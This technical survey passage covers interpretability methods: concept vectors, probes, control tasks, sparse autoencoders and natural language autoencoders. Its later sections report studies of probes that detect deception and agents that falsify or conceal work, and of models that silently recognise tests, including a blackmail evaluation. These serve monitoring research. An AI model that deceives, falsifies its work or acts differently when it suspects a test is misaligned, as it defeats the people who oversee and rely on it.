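Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "striped", and the gradient of the zebra score for one picture is (0.5, −0.2). The derivative along v is S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

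Any collection of pictures produces some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different set of random negatives each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless concept. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. But a concept can pass without being important. If the 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would pass easily.

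To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were reliable for some networks but not for others. Removing the captions showed whether a network depended on the picture or the text. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. The researchers also asked 50 people to identify the more important concept from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for one prediction. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

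TCAV gives better evidence than probe accuracy that a network uses a concept, because it involves the network's output. But a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, and if the vector for stripes also captures something correlated with stripes, the score would reflect both. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by how closely they matched a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the vector also captured suits and ties.

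### Concepts that need a region

A linear probe works only if a flat boundary separates positive from negative examples. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how this can fail in a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the network represents tigers as (1, 1), zebras as (−1, −1), lions as (1, −1) and cows as (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A probe for stripes would need w · h + b to be positive for tigers and zebras and negative for lions and cows. Adding the values for tigers and zebras gives 2b, because the coordinates cancel, so b must be positive. But the same sum for lions and cows requires b to be negative.

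Crabbé and van der Schaar represent such a concept by a region, which can have several separate parts. They start with a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is larger the closer two vectors are, and compute

density(h) = average κ between h and the positive examples − average κ between h and the negative examples

With κ(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²), the density is 0.48 at the tigers' and zebras' positions and −0.48 at the other two. The concept activation region is roughly the set of points where the density is positive. In practice, the researchers train a support vector classifier with this kind of kernel, which gives a similar boundary without comparing every new vector with every example.

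Their equivalent of the TCAV score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose vectors fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of each class that people had marked as showing the concept. The correlations for TCAR were 1.00 on handwritten digits, 0.99 on heartbeats and 0.86 on birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

This comparison favours TCAR because the two scores measure different things. If every zebra picture shows stripes but the network recognises zebras by their shape, TCAR should be near 1, but TCAV may not be. In that case, a low correlation between TCAV and the human annotations doesn't mean TCAV is wrong. The results still show that regions locate these concepts more accurately than flat boundaries do, especially in the last layers.

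*GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) deals with the same problem by computing a separate concept vector for each image and grouping similar vectors. One concept can then have several vectors, such as one for near instances of an object and another for distant ones.

### Why a probe can fit any labels

A curved boundary can fit accidental patterns that a flat one cannot, but a language model's representations have so many dimensions that even a flat boundary can fit almost any pattern.

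Suppose a researcher has 2,000 training vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They are in general position, which here means that none of them is a combination of the others. Give each vector hᵢ a label tᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A probe fits these labels perfectly if

w · hᵢ = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 2,000

These are 2,000 independent equations with 4,096 unknowns, so they have a solution for each of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. One solution is w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹t, where the rows of H are the vectors and t is the list of labels.

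In a plane, a line can separate three points in all eight possible ways, provided that they do not all lie on one line. With the four animals in the example, a line can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings. The two it cannot produce are the split into striped and plain and its reverse. Cover's theorem gives the count for any number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a constant b, a linear probe can fit half of all labellings of 8,194 points. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the theorem to explain why linear probes did better in early layers, which had more dimensions.

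Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a layer encodes the concept. Accuracy on held-out data is better evidence, since a probe fitted to labels set by coin tosses would be right only about half the time. But a probe may have learned a different pattern that also appears in the held-out data. For example, it could predict parts of speech quite well by memorising the most common one for each word.

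### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy such memorising could explain. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

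| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Making the hidden layer much smaller reduced this memorising, while dropout, the usual method at the time, did not reliably help.

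Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because a probe can identify words more easily there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memory is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since the vectors also identify words and so contribute to it. The paper's prompting-based probe reached 74% on randomly assigned parts of speech, which made it look unselective, although another test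 in the paper had suggested the opposite.

The design also has to suit the concept. Belinkov notes that random labels for each word make little sense if the concept is a property of a whole sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning can help it recover an answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

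### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In the paper's framing, two people have the same activation vectors, but only one knows the labels and has to send them to the other. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, a short message is enough.

In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Neither person has a trained probe at first, so the first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to shorten the next block:

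L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activation vectors)

Here pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. For example, eight yes-or-no labels could be sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take 0.64 and 0.30 bits. The total is 2.94 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. If another probe gave each correct label a probability of only 0.5 in the second block but did equally well on the third, the total would be 4.30 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the one with the higher total needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

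Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the same real and random part-of-speech labels. They report lengths in thousands of bits. The lengths given here come from a second version of the method, which includes the bits needed to send the probe itself.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Length, real | Length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
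| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |

In the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels had a longer description length. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in this layer for eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. Description length also separated the trained model more clearly than accuracy did from a model with random weights above the embeddings. A probe on the first layer of that random model still reached 95.7% accuracy on a similar task.

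A short code does not prove that the probe has found the intended concept. The method separates regular patterns from memorised ones, but a regular pattern can still be misleading. For example, if all the harmful requests in a dataset begin with "How to", a probe could quickly learn to detect that phrase and get a short code.

### What a probe measures

Belinkov points out that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms, which can mean quite different things.

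Pimentel and colleagues take a probe as a way to estimate how much information about a label T is present in a representation R. The mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's average prediction error in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a lower limit on the information the vector contains about the label. For English parts of speech and the language model BERT, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the probe's error was 0.23 bits, so the vectors contained at least about 3.38 bits. A more accurate probe raises this limit closer to the true amount. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best probe available, however complex it is, contrary to the usual advice.

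They also show that information defined this way reveals little about a network. If BERT produces a different vector for every word in every sentence, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. A perfect probe would measure how well the sentence determines the parts of speech, which is a fact about the language.

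Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Probes identified parts of speech better with BERT in only five of eleven languages. In theory, a perfect probe could never do worse with BERT than with fastText, because BERT's vectors identify both the word and its context. The real probes had limited training data, so the results partly reflect how hard the information was to extract.

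The second possible meaning is that the property is easy to extract, and ease of extraction does distinguish a network's vectors from raw text. Description length is one way to measure it. The number of layers in a probe is a poorer guide, since a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is large enough. In Belinkov's view, probing supports claims about relative ease, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another.

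Even if a probe can easily extract a property, the network may not represent it in a form that it uses for its task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property never varied, so knowing it could not help. Probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors. Researchers who removed a probed direction have also disagreed about whether the models had been using it.

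Researchers should choose a probe to suit the claim they want to test. To find out whether a medical model's vectors could reveal patients' identities, a researcher should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker would do the same. A researcher comparing two layers would do better to report selectivity or description length. To show that the model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher still needs an intervention.

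### Probes for harmful requests and deception

In recent safety work, researchers often try to detect dangerous behaviour from a language model's activations. Probes used for this have to work on inputs that differ from their training data, and many perform poorly on such inputs.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the collections used in training. They recognised between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

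A badly placed threshold could explain some of these failures, but not all. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless requests in an unfamiliar dataset but only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. No threshold could have produced that result if the probe had scored the harmful requests higher than the harmless ones.

A simple baseline would have raised doubts about the probes before they were tested on new data. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without using a language model. Its accuracy on the original collections ranged from 84 to 100% and was usually above 95%. When these counts alone allow such high accuracy, a probe's success is weak evidence that it has found anything deeper in the activations.

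The researchers then had GPT-4o replace harmful content with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In three models, the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o also reworded them, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% as harmless. The probes had evidently learned a pattern in the wording of the training requests, which was easier to learn than harmfulness. A probe trained on better-matched examples might still find a direction for harmfulness in the same activations.

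Transfer between subjects can be just as misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on a small model's true and false answers about geography, science or history perfectly separated true from false answers about the other two subjects. The paper warns, however, that the probes may have detected the prompt template that told the model to lie, which was the same for all three subjects. A stricter test would change both the subject and how the model is made to lie.

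*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested a larger change between training and test data. The researchers trained probes on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in more realistic situations in which Llama-3.3-70B responded deceptively. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. Ordinary chat is an easy comparison, though, because it also differs from these situations in subject. The researchers considered the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

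Later results show how much depends on that threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) studies AI agents that falsify or conceal things during tasks. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on the recorded actions of Gemini agents. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even the stricter threshold would produce about 100 false alarms a day in a system with 10,000 neutral turns a day. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which had processed the Gemini transcripts. It therefore detected signs of falsification in the text and provides no direct evidence about what Gemini's own activations represented.

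Restricting a probe to fewer directions may improve it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recorded a model's activations while it adopted various harmless and harmful personas, and found the few directions along which these activations varied most. Probes for deception and sycophancy that used only these directions worked better across datasets than probes on the full activation vectors. A restricted probe is less able to fit accidental features of its training data, but it will also miss any sign of deception outside those directions.

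## Learning features by reconstruction with sparse dictionaries and text autoencoders

Reconstruction methods turn each activation vector into a shorter description and learn to rebuild the vector from it. Depending on the method, the description is a cluster number, a few dictionary entries, or several sentences of English. Unlike probes, these methods do not need a list of concepts chosen in advance.

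### Clusters and factors in image networks

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which looks for the visual concepts behind one class of an image classifier.

1. Take about 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and store its activation vector.
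3. Group the vectors with k-means clustering, and discard segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by their TCAV scores for the class.

K-means chooses a fixed number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. In effect, it reconstructs each vector as the centre of its cluster.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes and tested the clusters on 30 people. Participants picked the odd one out of six image segments 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less when asked to describe a cluster in one word, with 56% on average giving the most common word or a synonym. ACE also found concepts that a researcher might not have thought to test. For the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys above the ball, and 48 of the 50 training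 images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

Clustering assigns each segment to one concept, even if the segment shows two. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this with non-negative matrix factorisation. They take random crops of the images and collect the activation vectors in a matrix A, with one row per crop. They then solve

minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖² with no negative numbers in U or W

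Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because neither matrix has negative entries, concepts add together without cancelling each other out.

Suppose a crop of a saw blade has the activation vector (2, 0), a crop of a tree trunk has (0, 1), and a crop with both has (2, 1). With two clusters, k-means groups the blade crop with the mixed crop and rebuilds both as (2, 0.5). The factorisation finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and rebuilds all three crops exactly, with the mixed crop as 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second.

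CRAFT uses the images the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. In one example, the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of shovels. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer into sub-concepts. When people saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, they chose the sub-concept as the better fit about 75% of the time.

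Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. When the network had to tell huskies from wolves, people who saw CRAFT's concepts were 1.38 times as accurate as people without explanations, compared with 1.15 times for ACE. When it had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, people with either kind of explanation did worse than those without (0.88 and 0.78 times as accurate).

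*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that these methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Each finds a dictionary of directions and a set of coefficients whose product approximates A. The table gives the paper's results for a late layer of ResNet50 and includes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation.

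| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Coefficients equal to zero | Change between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | One centre per vector | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA had the smallest reconstruction error, as a theorem guarantees, but it was the least stable and needed every direction to describe every image. It can also miss a concept that appears in all the images, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because the concept adds little variation. Choosing a method by reconstruction error alone would favour PCA despite these faults.

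### How a sparse autoencoder works

The image methods above usually learn fewer directions than the layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder usually learns more, but allows only a few of them to be active at once. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the activation of each dictionary feature from the activation vector h, and a decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the features' directions:

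fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · (h − c) + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and constant for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)

The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature in proportion to its activation, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

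The L1 penalty turns off unnecessary features, but it also makes the necessary ones too small. Suppose reconstructing an activation vector exactly requires one feature with a value of 1. If the autoencoder gives that feature the value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature's value is 0.9 instead of 1.

Two later designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k features with the highest encoder scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero unless its score exceeds that threshold. Suppose the scores for one input are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and those for another are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the top two scores for both inputs. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.3 keeps the same two for the first input but only 0.9 for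 the second. TopK therefore lets the analyst choose how many features to read, while JumpReLU lets that number vary with the input.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why an autoencoder can find the right directions and still get their activations wrong. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

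Any two of the directions dᵢ have an inner product of −0.5. Let the encoder use the same directions, with all constants zero, so that fᵢ(h) = ReLU(dᵢ · h).

If only the first feature is present, with size 1, then h = d₁. The inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU outputs (1, 0, 0). The decoder returns d₁, so the reconstruction is exact.

If the first two features are both present with size 1, then h = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The inner product with d₁ is now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the second feature partly cancels the first. The inner product with d₂ is also 0.5, and with d₃ it is −1. The encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), which is half of h.

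Training the encoder's weights cannot fix every case. The first feature should have the value 1 whether it occurs alone, with the second or with the third. These three inputs do not lie on one line, so w · h + b can equal 1 at all of them only if w is zero and b is 1, which would make the feature active on every input. If all three features are present with size 1, they add up to zero, and no method could distinguish this input from one with none of them. The dictionary works well only if its features seldom occur together, as in the earlier example with two features stored in one number.

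A slower algorithm could search for the smallest set of features that rebuilds each vector, and it would describe d₁ + d₂ correctly. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because they worried that such algorithms might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read from its activations. The encoder resembles the network's own MLP layers, so it should have similar limits. It also handles large datasets more easily.

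### Better reconstruction with less reliable features

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features in TopK autoencoders stay active when someone rewords the text. They trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features on GPT-2 with k set to 32, 64 or 128. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the largest dictionary's reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, but it also lowered the chance that a rare feature stayed active on a paraphrase, from 64.5% to 49.7% on average across dictionary sizes. Dictionary size made almost no difference to that chance.

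Rare features were often close to the cut-off. If a feature has a score of 0.52 and the next one has 0.51, a small change in wording can reverse their order. Among the active features nearest the cut-off, 94.1% became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. An extra training objective that kept active features above their closest competitors improved the reliability of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. Some of the remaining deactivations may be correct, because a feature that represents a particular wording should turn off when the wording changes.

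### What large dictionaries found

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features in detail and argued that its typical feature was interpretable, unlike the model's typical neuron. Some features stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match vectors that the dictionary reconstructed poorly.

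In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger, publicly available model. Together, the two projects found features that seemed to correspond to concepts, named entities, grammatical patterns and safety-relevant behaviour.

In the early work, Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them. They wanted people to be able to describe when each feature activates, the feature's effects on later layers to fit that description, and the features together to account for much of what the layer does. The reconstruction error does not measure whether people can describe a feature. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training would be just as successful if nobody could interpret a single direction.

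Features are therefore named after training, usually from the inputs that activate them most, so they are prone to the same labelling errors as neurons. If the strongest inputs for a feature are all apologies in customer emails, "apology" and "customer email" both fit, and the reconstruction error is the same whichever label the analyst picks. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to name a feature from its direction, without example inputs, but these names also need checking. A high automated labelling score is not a sufficient check, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that dictionaries for networks with random weights often score about as well as dictionaries for trained networks.

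### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. In an invented example, a layer represents poodles as (1, 0.2) and terriers as (1, −0.2). A dictionary with room for only one dog feature can use the direction (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.04 for each breed. A larger dictionary can give each breed its own direction and reconstruct both exactly, still with one active feature per input. Two breed features then replace the general dog feature, a change called feature splitting. An analyst who searched the larger dictionary for "dog" might find only "poodle" and conclude that the network represents no broader category.

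Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature remains but has gaps. Suppose the layer adds (1, 0) for any animal and a further (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A cat is then (1, 0) and a dog is (1, 1). An analyst would hope for one feature per concept:

- **Separate features:** "animal" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1). Rebuilding a dog takes both features at 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ.
- **Absorbed feature:** "animal" is still (1, 0), but the dog feature is (0.71, 0.71). Rebuilding a dog takes only the dog feature, at 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ.

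Both dictionaries reconstruct cats and dogs exactly, but the one with the absorbed feature has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "animal" feature is active on cats and horses but not on dogs, because the dog feature includes the animal part. The inputs that activate the "animal" feature most would all show animals, so a researcher reading them could mistake it for a general animal detector, when it would miss every dog.

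The sparsity that makes a dictionary easy to read causes the error in this example. A smaller λ would weaken the incentive, but more features would be active on each input.

### No single set of basic parts

Leask and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoder dictionaries of different sizes do not lead to one set of basic features, which makes the autoencoders harder to trust. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite that work as evidence that many current methods do not reliably recover a "canonical" set of features. Even dictionaries of the same size can differ if training starts from different random numbers.

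Squires and Ravikumar show with a small example why more data may not reveal which concepts produce a network's activations. Suppose an activation has the value u half the time and v the other half. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and another that always produces v. A rival explanation is that concept A produces u in 50% of all cases and v in 25%, while concept B produces v in the remaining 25%. Both explanations predict the same activations, but v always comes from the same concept in the first and is equally likely to come from A or B in the second.

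Choosing between such explanations requires further assumptions, such as how many concepts can occur together or how they combine. A sparse autoencoder's size and sparsity rule set some of these assumptions. The statement "the network has a poodle feature" is therefore about both the network and a particular dictionary, since another dictionary might describe the same activations without a poodle feature.

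### Rebuilding an activation from a text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses English instead of a learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA uses two models, both made from copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector h takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a text z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only this text. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map, and it outputs a vector R(z). Training minimises the average squared error over many activation vectors and the texts that the verbalizer writes about them:

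L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the gradient of the error cannot pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer's reward is −‖h − R(z)‖², so training samples texts for an activation and raises the probability of those with smaller errors.

They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

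Here h̄ is the average activation vector. If always guessing this average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Starting from plain copies of the model did not work well. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation as a word, so it produced nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer then learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty during this stage kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

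In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text that people could not understand but the reconstructor could still use, so the FVE kept rising. In the final autoencoders, translating the text into French or shuffling its parts reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Confabulated details

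A verbalizer's text can be readable but wrong. One verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. They found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and that even false claims were usually related to the passage.

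Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model acting as judge split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the passage that produced the activation. Between 76 and 93% of the claims had no support in the passage or contradicted it. These figures do not directly measure errors about the network. For example, if a verbalizer correctly reported the word that the network expects next, the judge would count the claim as unsupported because the word is not in the passage yet.

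The same texts were still informative. Another judge, given only the text, picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. A text with the false detail "the king signed a treaty" can still help identify a passage about a king's council because it gives the subject and style.

The two groups disagree about how training affects confabulation. In Anthropic's three Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). The difference may come from the models or the judges, but better reconstruction did not make the texts more accurate in either case.

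### From single readings to a global account

A dictionary feature has the same direction on every input, so naming it makes a claim about the model in general. An NLA text describes only one activation vector, so an analyst has to combine many texts to make such a claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while investigating why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. They ran the verbalizer over five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the texts mentioned each language. The texts mentioned the language the model later used well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not simply naming languages at random. The pattern suggested that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers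 had not, and the researchers later found training data of this kind.

They also used many readings to estimate how often the model represented a conversation as a test without saying so. For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader read the text for each one. If any of the texts described a test, the conversation counted as "aware". In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations counted as aware, compared with 4% (2 of 50) of ordinary coding sessions. Both of those coding sessions were about designing evaluations.

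Because a conversation counts if any of its texts qualifies, a small error rate per text can produce many wrongly flagged conversations. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of texts, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of all conversations. The ordinary sessions show that errors were rarer than this, but the percentages are better for comparing groups than for estimating how often the model suspects a test. The method can also miss cases. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the 50 readings detected suspicion of a test less often than the model openly stated it, partly because its responses ran to thousands of tokens.

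Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for nearby tokens. They recommend looking for recurring themes and then checking them by other means. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of text, so they consider it impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Starting from false statements

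Claude's descriptions in the warm start are guesses about what a model might represent. In a July 2026 study, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much the result depends on these guesses. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal descriptions. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to each passage, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from 14th-century Portugal. They then had Claude judge how many of the verbalizers' claims were plausible, meaning accurate about the passage.

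| Starting descriptions | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements almost caught up with the normal autoencoder in reconstruction, although 99.3% of its final claims were implausible. Training made its claims only slightly more plausible and made the normal autoencoder's claims less plausible.

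False texts can work this well because they still contain useful clues. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else, and these words are especially important for rebuilding the activation. The false statements may also vary consistently with the subject. If the verbalizer mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever a passage is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat Portugal as a sign of Latin America.

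In another experiment, Claude ended every description with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared from all the texts within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without adding information. Training removed this false statement but kept other false statements that helped reconstruction.

The study used one small model and less training data than Anthropic did, and larger autoencoders may be more accurate. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than theirs, but 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed, but it gives no reason to prefer the autoencoder with the higher FVE.

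### Why good reconstruction does not certify an explanation

Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" for activations related to cats and "dog" for those related to dogs. If we swap the two words in every text and train the reconstructor on the swapped texts, it can learn to turn "dog" into a cat activation. If it learns this perfectly, the error is the same as before. The loss depends on whether the texts distinguish the activations, and any consistent code can do that.

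The reconstructor starts as a language model that has already learned what words mean, so true statements should be easier for it to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence of this when they deleted individual claims from the texts. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim also increased the error more if the claim was related to the passage, and the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. Zhang and Turner's results suggest that this advantage of true statements is too weak to correct a bad start.

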